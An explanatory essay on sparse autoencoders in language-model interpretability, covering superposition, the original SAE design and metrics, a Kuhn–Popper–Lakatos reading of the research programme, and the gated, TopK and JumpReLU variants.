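# Sparse autoencoder variants, 2023–2025: cumulative progress or refinement of an untested premise?

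## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does it assume?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes in the list of numbers that the larger network computes at some layer and reconstructs that list by adding up a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as Arabic script or a legal citation, so that a person can tell what the larger network represents at that moment. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs by studying their internal parts. The method became popular for language models in 2023. Over the next two years researchers published many variants, most of them meant to fix a fault in an earlier version, but they largely kept the basic assumptions of the first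 design.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). In some layers, each number is the output of one artificial neuron. Studying such a layer by working out what each neuron responds to mostly fails in language models, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

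The best-known explanation of polysemanticity is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents. On this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and there are more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Many can be almost at right angles, though, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. A single neuron would then respond a little to many features at once, which makes it polysemantic.

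For example, suppose three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the one feature at its correct strength. If the second feature is also present at strength 2, the vector becomes (1, √3), and both features get a value of 1 instead of 2. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present. So the scheme works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once.

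Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on synthetic data, so they knew the features in advance. Each network compressed a list of feature values *x* into fewer dimensions as *h = Wx* and was trained to reconstruct it as ReLU(*Wᵀh + b*). ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity, or how often each feature was absent. When the features were almost always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalize to real networks.

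### From toy data to language models

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition, if it occurs in real networks: train networks that lack it, find the overlapping directions afterwards in an ordinary network, or combine the two. The second is a problem that Bruno Olshausen and David Field worked on in the 1990s, under the name of sparse coding, as a possible account of how the visual cortex processes images. Sparse coding rebuilds each input from a few elements of a dictionary that holds more elements than the input has dimensions.

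Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, working at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested the idea in their interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They generated artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, and trained a very simple autoencoder on these activations. They scored it by finding the learned direction most similar to each true one and averaging the similarities. Somewhat to their surprise, the learned directions matched the true ones closely. The results were much less clear on a real six-layer language model, where dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions.

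Two larger studies followed in 2023. In September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) applied SAEs to two small open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Sharkey supervised the project. In October, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied SAEs to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons.

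The Anthropic team had first tried to train networks without superposition, but gave up because neurons can become polysemantic even without it. Suppose a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and has to tell apart four equally likely contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the average prediction loss is about 0.82. If it fires in two unrelated contexts, the loss falls to about 0.69, so training favors a polysemantic neuron.

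They also chose an SAE over more powerful methods of sparse coding because it scales easily to billions of examples. In addition, an SAE is about as powerful as one of the language model's own layers, so it is less likely than a stronger algorithm to extract features from the activations that the model itself cannot extract.

### The first design in full

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activation vector *x* into a long list of non-negative numbers, one for each unit, or latent:

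$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ is a pattern that the encoder looks for, and the bias $b_e$ sets how strong the match must be before the latent becomes active. The decoder then adds up one direction $d_i$ per latent, in proportion to how active that latent is:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The directions $d_i$ together form the dictionary, and their number is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries from 512 latents wide up to 131,072, on 8 billion activation vectors, and gave most of their attention to one with 4,096. Cunningham and colleagues used a leaner version in which the decoder reuses the encoder's matrix. The language model stays frozen throughout, and nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Training only minimizes this loss:

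$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared error rewards faithful reconstruction. The other term is an L1 penalty on the total activation of the latents, weighted by λ. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so the L1 penalty serves as a substitute. It also pulls the activations of the right latents below their proper values, an effect called shrinkage that several later variants try to correct. Every $d_i$ is fixed at length one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the activations and doubling all the directions.

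An example with three features in the plane shows why the penalty matters. Suppose only one feature occurs at a time, always with strength 2. A dictionary that holds the three true directions rebuilds every point perfectly with one active latent and a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with four latents along the plane's two axes, one each for left, right, up and down, also rebuilds every point perfectly, but it needs two latents for the point (−1, √3), with activations 1 and 1.73, for a penalty of 2.73λ. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so only the penalty favors the right one. In Conjecture's toy data, setting λ too low likewise gave good reconstruction but poor learned directions, while setting it too high made reconstruction collapse. The range in between spanned almost a factor of ten.

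The same encoder and decoder are still the standard form. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) introduces SAEs with nearly the same equations. It leaves open the activation function and the sparsity constraint, which many variants change.

### How researchers score an SAE

Nearly all the later work uses *L0* and *explained variance*. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. Raising λ lowers L0 and usually lowers explained variance too, so a fair comparison between two SAEs requires the whole curve of explained variance against L0, known as the sparsity–fidelity trade-off.

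A small squared error could still remove something that the language model depends on. *Loss recovered* checks for this. The researcher runs the model on the same text in three conditions: untouched, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the layer's activations, and with those activations set to zero. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

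The 4,096-latent dictionary of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the loss, and their widest, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%. They advised treating such percentages very cautiously, because they expected a long tail of rare features, in which each further percent takes more and more latents. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the reconstruction, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, lower being better) rose from 25 to 40, which is a large loss of information for a method meant to explain what the layer holds.

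*Dead latents* are units that never become active and so waste part of the dictionary. In the 4,096-latent run, 168 latents were active on none of 100 million examples, even though the team had periodically reset idle latents during training. Cunningham and colleagues had more trouble with the layers of neurons than with the residual stream, the running sum that a model passes from layer to layer. A dictionary with twice as many latents as the layer had neurons could end up with fewer than half of its latents active enough to study.

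These numbers are proxy metrics, and none of them measures whether an SAE found the network's own features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single better score. One candidate, based on information theory, failed because it could be higher for a run with hundreds of active latents per input than for a sparser one. They instead relied on manual inspection of latents, reconstruction error, activation frequency and tests on toy data.

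### Three claims in one premise

Cunningham and colleagues stated their assumptions unusually clearly. They supposed that every activation vector is a sparse linear combination of unknown "ground truth" directions, and they wanted a dictionary containing a close match for each one. This involves two claims, and the reason for caring about either adds a third.

The *representation claim* is that a network's activations are sparse sums of fixed feature directions. The *recovery claim* is that training for sparse reconstruction finds those directions. The *usefulness claim* is that the resulting latents let people do things that simpler methods do less well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey from October 2026, makes a related division in its subtitle between recoverability, interpretability and utility.

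The representation claim can be true even when an SAE fails to recover the features. Suppose a network stores "royal" and "male" along two perpendicular directions, and in the training text the two always occur together with strength 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. An SAE with one merged latent, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of 1.41λ. The second SAE has the lower loss but the wrong dictionary, and it will misread inputs that are royal but not male, such as "queen".

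An SAE can recover a feature correctly and still not be useful. For example, an SAE might find the exact direction along which a model represents French text. But someone who wants to detect French could also collect a few hundred labelled sentences and fit a linear classifier to the activations. If the classifier detects French equally well, the SAE hasn't helped that user, even though it has found something true about the network.

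Usefulness does not require the other two. Suppose a network stores the hour of the day as a position on a circle, with no separate direction for each hour. An SAE trained on it has no fixed directions to recover, but it may still cover the circle with a dozen latents, and the one that responds to "around midnight" could help someone filter logs. The only strict dependence is that recovery requires representation, since nobody can find directions that do not exist.

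### What the founding papers showed for each claim

The case for the representation claim was largely inherited from earlier work, and direct tests came only later. Elhage and colleagues pointed to word embeddings, which represent words as vectors so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", and to neurons in image models that respond to a single visual pattern. They added a theoretical argument: network layers consist mostly of linear operations, and a linear operation can read off a direction in one step. Bricken and colleagues' work left them more confident that some version of the hypothesis is true, but they took no position on whether a network is made up of features or whether features are only a convenient description. They also allowed that some features might be curved surfaces with more than one dimension. Cunningham and colleagues found that as they varied λ, accuracy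 traded off smoothly against sparsity, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural number of active features. They took this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists.

Recovery had firm support on artificial data, from Conjecture's experiments and from an existing proof that L1 minimization can find the true directions under suitable conditions. In a real language model the true directions are unknown, so the 2023 papers evaluated whether the latents made sense to a reader. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each latent based on text where it was active, then had GPT-3.5 use that description to predict the latent's activity on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, SAE latents clearly beat random directions and two classical decompositions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent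 component analysis (ICA). By layer 4 they were level with ICA, and in the last layer the gain was minimal. The absolute scores were modest. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Bricken and colleagues had stronger individual cases. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of their training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activate one latent and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Suppressing that latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic, an effect that played no part in the SAE's training. No single neuron did anything comparable. They said they chose this example because it was easy to check. For a broader sample, one team member rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. When they trained a second language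 model from a different random start, the typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its counterpart in that model, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

These results show that the latents are easier to read than neurons and partly recur across models, but they are weaker evidence that the latents are the features the network itself uses. Results from the same study are a reason for doubt. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and wider ones had over a hundred for the word "the" in different contexts. The network may represent "the in physics" separately from "the in mathematics", or it may store "the" and "physics" separately and the L1 penalty has fused them, because one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than two. Bricken and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation, at least to some extent, but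 had no test to settle it. Looking back on the Conjecture report, Sharkey thought that SAEs probably find directions that are separable in the data but not the ones that matter most to the network's computation.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the latents responded to single tokens, and others made little sense to them. They concluded that the trained model has richer structure of its own. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found broadly similar SAE quality scores for random and trained models, so the earlier conclusion, which was based on inspecting latents by eye, is hard to rely on.

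The claim that SAEs are useful had the least evidence behind it. Cunningham and colleagues took sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", changed one of the names, and counted how many latents they had to edit before Pythia-410M answered as if it had read the changed sentence. They needed fewer edits than with PCA components, but the sparser dictionaries could not move the model's output fully to the target because their reconstructions had lost some of the information. Bricken and colleagues showed that fixing a latent at a high value steers the generated text; for example, their model writes Arabic script when the Arabic latent is set high. They also listed possible uses for a good decomposition, including monitoring a model for particular features and changing its behaviour predictably. Cunningham and colleagues described an ambitious dream of a complete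 list of a model's features that could guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. Neither team compared its SAE with a classifier trained on labelled examples, or with any other method built for a specific practical job.

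## What is normal science, and when does it count as progress?

Researchers who published SAE variants after 2023 mostly took the method as given and repaired its faults, without settling whether the representation, recovery and usefulness claims were true. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists usually work this way, and he called such work normal science. The philosopher Karl Popper thought it dangerous, and another philosopher, Imre Lakatos, proposed a way to tell when a series of repairs is making progress.

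### Exemplars and puzzles

Kuhn spent the academic year 1958–59 among social scientists, and their open disagreements about which problems and methods were legitimate surprised him. Astronomers and chemists seldom argued about such things. He attributed the difference to paradigms, his term for achievements that give a research community its model problems and solutions for a time. One sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two different uses of the word in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, so in a 1969 postscript Kuhn separated two meanings. The first is the framework, the whole set of laws, models and values that a community shares. The second is the *exemplar*, a concrete solved problem that people use as a model for solving others.

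One of Kuhn's examples starts with Galileo, who found that a ball rolling down a slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another slope. Galileo learned to see this as like a swinging pendulum with all its weight at one point. Christiaan Huygens then analysed a solid pendulum by imagining it as many of Galileo's point pendulums joined together. Daniel Bernoulli worked out how fast water leaves a hole in a tank by treating the particles of water like the parts of Huygens's pendulum. All three solutions rest on one law, "Actual descent equals potential ascent", but those words mean little to someone who has not seen the earlier cases.

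In this account, a *puzzle* is a problem that the framework leads people to believe they can solve if they are skilled enough. Kuhn's counterexample is a jigsaw with pieces drawn at random from two boxes. It may have no solution, so failing to solve it isn't evidence of a lack of skill. A puzzle also has rules about what counts as a solution, so someone who arranges the pieces of a jigsaw into a prettier picture than the one on the box has not solved it.

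*Normal science* is solving such puzzles within an accepted framework. Scientists measure the facts that are important to the framework, bring its predictions closer to observation, and work out what it left vague. For instance, Newton's theory of gravity includes a constant that fixes the strength of the attraction between two masses. Newton could solve his own problems without knowing its value, and for a century after his *Principia* nobody built an apparatus that could measure it. Physicists have been improving the measurement ever since.

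### Failed puzzles, anomalies and crises

When someone fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the person before the framework. Kuhn cites the proverb about the poor carpenter who blames his tools. He explained why at a London symposium in July 1965, in a paper published in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave 1970). Scientists test things all the time, but they are usually testing their own guesses about how a problem fits into accepted theory, for example that one component of a diet is making laboratory rats fat. If the test fails, they drop the guess and keep the theory, because the theory supplied the rules of the test.

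This persistence sometimes succeeds, though it can look like stubbornness. For sixty years after Newton first did the calculation, his theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematics had been wrong and the law did not need changing. Astronomers also set aside a discrepancy in the motion of Mercury, but Newton's theory never accounted for it, and general relativity eventually did. While a discrepancy is still unexplained, it is hard to know whether the existing theory can account for it.

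An *anomaly* is a result that goes against what the framework leads researchers to expect and does not readily fit into it. Researchers can easily miss one because their standard instruments and procedures are built around what they expect to find. In the 1770s, chemists tested the "goodness" of air by mixing two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measuring the gas that was left. Ordinary air left one volume, and they believed that every other gas would leave more. When Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier tested oxygen, about one volume was left, so both took it for a kind of ordinary air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley used four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost no gas was left. Kuhn concluded that Priestley's commitment to the standard test had also committed him to the view that no gas could behave as oxygen does.

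Most anomalies cause no alarm. One may lead to a *crisis* if it calls a fundamental law into question, blocks an important application, or goes unresolved for long enough despite the efforts of the field's best researchers. Researchers then start to modify the framework itself in different ways, until they no longer quite agree on what it is. By the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory, on which burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, as there were chemists studying gases. Kuhn considered this proliferation a very common symptom of crisis. Another warning sign is that a framework's complexity grows much faster than its accuracy, as happened over the centuries with Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy. Correcting an error in one part of that system was likely to produce an error in another.

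A crisis can end when normal research solves the problem, when the field shelves it for a later generation, or when a new framework replaces the old one. Scientists don't abandon a framework until they have another. They may also disagree about whether there is a crisis, because the same problem can look like a puzzle to one person and a refutation to another. Priestley thought he had fitted his results into the phlogiston theory, while Lavoisier saw them as evidence against it. So no single experiment can settle a claim like Lee Sharkey's that interpretability is in crisis.

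### Why narrow work can be productive

Kuhn admitted that normal science has a "drastically restricted vision", but he thought the restriction was essential because people will spend years on a difficult measurement only if they are confident that it matters. Before the middle of the eighteenth century, rival schools of electrical research each had to justify their subject's foundations anew. Once researchers shared Benjamin Franklin's theory, they could study a few effects in much greater detail. They also used theory to design their apparatus. Experimenters who had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances found no simple pattern, but Charles-Augustin de Coulomb found his law with special apparatus, which he designed on the assumption that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance.

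Narrow work also makes anomalies visible, because only people who know precisely what to expect can tell that something has gone wrong. Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays after he noticed a screen glowing during an experiment in which it should have stayed dark. At least one other investigator had seen the same glow without discovering X-rays. General objections often have no effect. Leibniz and others criticised Newton's idea of absolute space with good logical arguments, but they did not connect these to any problem that physicists were having, and the criticism was forgotten until the late nineteenth century.

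Normal science, in Kuhn's words, is "a highly cumulative enterprise". On his account, refining an unquestioned premise is the usual way to make cumulative progress, so a series of SAE variants could easily do both. He also held that at least part of what normal science achieves always proves permanent, but this does not help us identify which part. Chemists who believed in phlogiston developed good techniques for telling one gas from another, and those techniques did not depend on phlogiston being real.

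### What Popper and Lakatos demanded

Popper, who chaired the 1965 symposium, held that scientists put forward theories and test them against experience, and that knowledge grows mainly when a test overthrows an accepted theory and a better one replaces it. One of his favourite cases was the 1919 eclipse expedition, which tested Einstein's general relativity. His objection to normal science, in his paper "Normal Science and its Dangers" in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, follows from this view of how knowledge grows, because researchers who blame every failure on their own lack of skill can work for years without giving the theory a chance to fail.

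Kuhn, in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, answered that the kind of tests Popper admired are rare, and that scientists need normal science to find out where and how to test a theory. This is a good answer for astronomy, where predictions were so exact that everybody could see when one was wrong, as with the moon's perigee. It is weaker for a field whose measurements are too imprecise to show that a theory is wrong, because normal work may never produce the anomalies that are supposed to prompt a correction.

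Lakatos tried to combine the two views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes the result as a radical revision of Popper's criterion for telling science from non-science. Lakatos judged research programmes rather than single theories. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, each programme has a hard core of laws that its members will not give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they may revise. When a prediction fails, they change the belt to save the core. Lakatos did not object to this in itself, but he asked what else the change produced.

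A change is *theoretically progressive* if it predicts a new and unexpected fact, and a programme is *empirically progressive* if at least some of those predictions turn out to be correct. A programme that only patches old failures is *degenerating*. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and assumed an unknown planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the calculated position. That change was progressive in both senses. Some astronomers also tried to explain Mercury's orbit by predicting a planet nearer the sun, but nobody ever found it, so that change was only theoretically progressive. Chemists who suggested that phlogiston has negative weight were explaining something they already knew, that metals get heavier when roasted. If the suggestion led to nothing else, it was only a patch. Lakatos wanted people to treat young programmes leniently,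 since a good one may need time before its predictions succeed.

### Sparse autoencoders in these terms

For SAEs, the framework is the representation claim, and the exemplar is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, together with Conjecture's success on artificial data. Researchers then treated real language models as larger cases of the same problem. Shrinkage is a puzzle with a known cause, the L1 penalty, and researchers have good reason to expect a solution. Feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on inputs where a more specific latent activates instead, is a less secure example, because it has the expected kind of solution only if the network represents the general feature separately. Otherwise, like the jigsaw from two boxes, it may have no solution. The recovery claim is closer to the protective belt, since a researcher who finds a bad latent can blame the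 training method and keep the representation claim.

### Three tests for a series of fixes

These views suggest three questions to ask about the variants:

1. Does a gain survive equal tuning, matched sparsity and repeated runs?
2. Does a fix also succeed at something its designers did not build it for?
3. Could any result of the work have counted against the premise?

Researchers need to compare designs under equal conditions to know whether anyone has solved the puzzle. Otherwise, a difference in L0 or a lucky run can look like a better design. Suppose two designs are equally good, and their scores are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of one point. If a researcher trains the new design ten times and reports the best run, it will typically beat the old design's average by about 1.5 points. A field could report a series of such improvements without making any progress.

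The question about unplanned successes adapts Lakatos's demand for new facts. If a designer adds a training loss term that penalizes absorption and the absorption score falls, the designer has solved the puzzle as stated. But if absorption was hiding features of the network, reducing it should have other effects too. The latents might match known features more closely in artificial data, or detect a concept better in an unfamiliar kind of text. Checking whether the change made anything worse is equally important, since correcting Ptolemy's system in one place often led to an error elsewhere.

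The third question, Popper's, is whether the research could have produced evidence against the representation claim. Comparing two SAEs by explained variance could not, whichever scores higher. The experiment by Bricken and colleagues with shuffled weights could, because finding equally meaningful latents in a scrambled network would have been evidence against the whole approach. It would be unreasonable to expect such an experiment in every paper, and Kuhn would say that a field in which every paper included one would get little done, so the question is better asked of several years of work taken together. Even then, a bad result needs careful interpretation, because an SAE that fails to find a feature may mean either that the network has no such direction or that the training missed it. Tests on networks with known features can isolate the training method, while direct study of how activations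 are arranged bears on the representation claim.

### Where the analogy is weak

Kuhn was writing about mature sciences, in which he thought the framework supplies challenging puzzles, clues to their solution and a guarantee that a clever enough researcher will succeed. He considered it an open question which parts of social science had matured this far. In 2023, research on language-model SAEs had a single promising method and no agreed way to tell whether it had worked, much less than Newton's successors had. The field's small size doesn't prevent Kuhn's account from applying, since he allowed that even a community of fewer than twenty-five people can have a revolution. But the field is also young, and research in a crisis looks much like research in a field that has not yet settled on a framework. Many competing versions are normal in both cases, so the number of SAE variants can't show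 which state the field is in.

A more serious difficulty is that an SAE is also a tool, and a tool can improve without a true theory behind it. Ptolemy put the earth at the centre of the universe, yet his predictions for the planets were as good as Copernicus's, and Kuhn noted that Ptolemy's astronomy of the stars was still widely used as an engineering approximation. People who want an SAE only for practical jobs can worry less about whether the premise is true, but they still have to ask whether the new version does the job better than the old one, and better than a tool that takes fewer resources and doesn't rely on the premise.

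## How did gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders improve on the first design?

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere published four new SAE encoders: gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK. Each changes how the SAE selects its active latents and either removes the L1 penalty or limits what it affects, because that penalty causes shrinkage. At the same L0, the new designs reconstruct a language model's activations much better than the first design. However, human ratings of how easy the latents were to interpret hardly changed.

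### Why an L1 penalty causes shrinkage

Take a single latent whose direction matches a feature exactly. The feature is present with strength *a*, and the latent has activation *z*. Its contribution to the loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda |z|$$

For positive *z* the derivative is −2(*a* − *z*) + λ, which equals zero at *z* = *a* − λ/2. The loss is lowest there if *a* is greater than λ/2, and at *z* = 0 otherwise. With *a* = 3 and λ = 1, the loss is lowest at *z* = 2.5. So even when an SAE has learned exactly the right feature, minimizing the loss makes it underestimate the feature's strength.

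The penalty subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak activations lose the largest share of their value. At λ = 1 it subtracts 0.5, which is 17% of a feature of strength 3 but more than 60% of one of strength 0.8.

A penalty on the number of active latents instead sets weak activations to zero and leaves strong ones unchanged. If each active latent adds λ to the loss whatever its strength, then setting *z* = *a* gives a loss of λ and setting *z* = 0 gives a loss of *a*². The minimum is at *z* = *a* if *a*² is greater than λ, and at zero otherwise.

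A ReLU encoder can underestimate activations for another reason. When feature directions overlap, a latent's pre-activation (its value before the activation function) may be slightly positive even though its feature is absent. The encoder can remove this interference by lowering the latent's bias, but that also lowers the true activations. If the interference reaches 0.4, a bias of −0.4 removes it but reduces a true activation of 3.0 to 2.6. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tradeoff in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where a nonlinear decoder suppresses interference but shrinks the values that should remain.

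### Gated SAEs

An encoder has to detect which features are present and estimate how strong each one is. The L1 penalty is useful for detection and harmful for estimation, so Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the two jobs:

$$f(x) = \mathbf{1}\big[W_g(x - b_d) + b_g > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_m(x - b_d) + b_m\big)$$

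The first factor is the gate, which is one or zero for each latent. The second is each latent's strength, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

The gate is hard to train because a step function is flat almost everywhere, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient for it. The Google DeepMind team therefore worked with the gate's pre-activations π, before the step, and used a loss with three terms:

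$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)) \rVert_2^2$$

The L1 penalty now applies only to the gate. Alone, it would close every gate, so the last term requires the gate's pre-activations to produce a good reconstruction too. This second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the penalty doesn't distort the dictionary. Results got worse when the team let this term update the decoder. The gate's own values can still shrink, but this no longer matters much because the other path sets the feature strengths.

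Two complete encoders would add a lot of parameters, so the team gave each latent the same direction in both paths, with a separate scale and bias. This adds only two numbers per latent. A version with two independent encoders was more flexible but did slightly worse.

They tested the design on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. The additional loss term adds 50% to the computation in each training step, so they compared gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs that were 50% wider. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss at any given L0, and at many sites they needed half as many active latents to recover the same amount. The team also measured shrinkage from the length of the reconstructed vectors, on a scale where 1 means no shrinkage. Gated SAEs scored about 1, while ReLU SAEs scored below 1 and dropped further as λ increased.

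Shrinkage was only a small part of what was wrong with the first design. On the one-layer model, the team froze a trained ReLU SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for the strength of each latent. This removed the shrinkage but gave little of the gated SAE's improvement. The rest apparently came from better encoder and decoder directions, so the L1 penalty had both lowered the activations and led training to a worse dictionary. Separating detection from estimation therefore fixed more than shrinkage, although the benefit was still in reconstruction.

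### TopK SAEs

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty altogether. Their team at OpenAI used an activation function that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013, which keeps the *k* largest pre-activations and sets all the others to zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d)\big), \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

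Choosing *k* fixes L0 directly. With a penalty, a researcher has to train several SAEs with different values of λ to get near a desired L0, and may still end up comparing two designs at different sparsities.

To test for shrinkage, the OpenAI team held the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed in trained SAEs and searched for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. These tended to be higher than the SAE's own activations for ReLU SAEs, with no consistent difference for TopK SAEs. Using the better activations closed only part of the gap between the two designs, which agrees with the gated experiment.

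Dead latents are a serious problem in very wide SAEs. A latent outside the top *k* gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so if it drops out of the top *k* early in training, it may never become active again. The team found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Anthropic had earlier trained an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million stayed alive.

Two measures solved most of this. The team started each latent with its encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and they added an auxiliary loss. During training they flagged a latent as dead if it had not been active for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million. They then took the main reconstruction's error, *e* = *x* − *x̂*, and trained the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, usually 512 of them, to reconstruct it:

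$$L_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

Dead latents thus learn directions that the rest of the dictionary is missing. The auxiliary loss typically has a weight of 1/32 and adds about 10% to the computation. With both measures, the team trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, and only 7% of its latents were dead. Researchers still use the auxiliary loss, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to a design that selects the largest activations from several layers together.

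TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ReLU autoencoders at equal L0, and their advantage grew with the number of latents. Their squared error was about the same as that of gated autoencoders. When reconstructions replaced the real activations, the language model's loss was lower with TopK than with any of the alternatives.

The GPT-4 result also shows that the loss-recovered metric can make an SAE look better than it is. The 16-million-latent SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with that SAE spliced in had the same loss as a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computation. The metric's baseline is the model with its residual stream set to zero, which damages a language model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

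Gao and colleagues found that the squared error fell smoothly as they added latents, but their best-fitting curve levelled off at a floor, which for 32 active latents was about 20% of the variance. They suggested that the floor might exist because activations contain other kinds of structure, or in the extreme case noise with no structure. The formula must fail at some width, because an infinitely wide SAE could cover the whole space with directions and reconstruct any input with a single latent. Such an SAE would explain nothing, which they gave as a reason why better reconstruction at a given L0 isn't always an improvement.

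### JumpReLU SAEs

Many of the researchers who developed the gated SAE followed it with a simpler design. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced the ReLU with a function that has a threshold θ, learned separately for each latent:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a JumpReLU autoencoder, a threshold of 0.4 removes interference below 0.4 and leaves an activation of 3.0 unchanged. The loss penalizes L0, the number of active latents, directly by adding λ times L0 to the squared error.

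Earlier designs had avoided this penalty because it provides no useful gradient. If θ moves slightly, the set of active latents for a given input almost always stays the same, so the loss doesn't change. But over a large set of inputs, a few pre-activations will lie close enough to θ for the small move to matter. The average loss therefore does have a gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

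Here $\pi_i$ is the latent's pre-activation, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often it lands at the threshold. The expectation is the error added by switching the latent off in these borderline cases, and λ is the penalty avoided. Training raises the threshold when λ is larger than the added error and lowers it when λ is smaller. For an isolated latent that estimates its feature's strength correctly, switching off an activation of size θ adds θ² to the error, so the threshold settles where θ² = λ. If λ is 0.49, θ is 0.7. The one-latent calculation gave the same rule for the penalty on a count.

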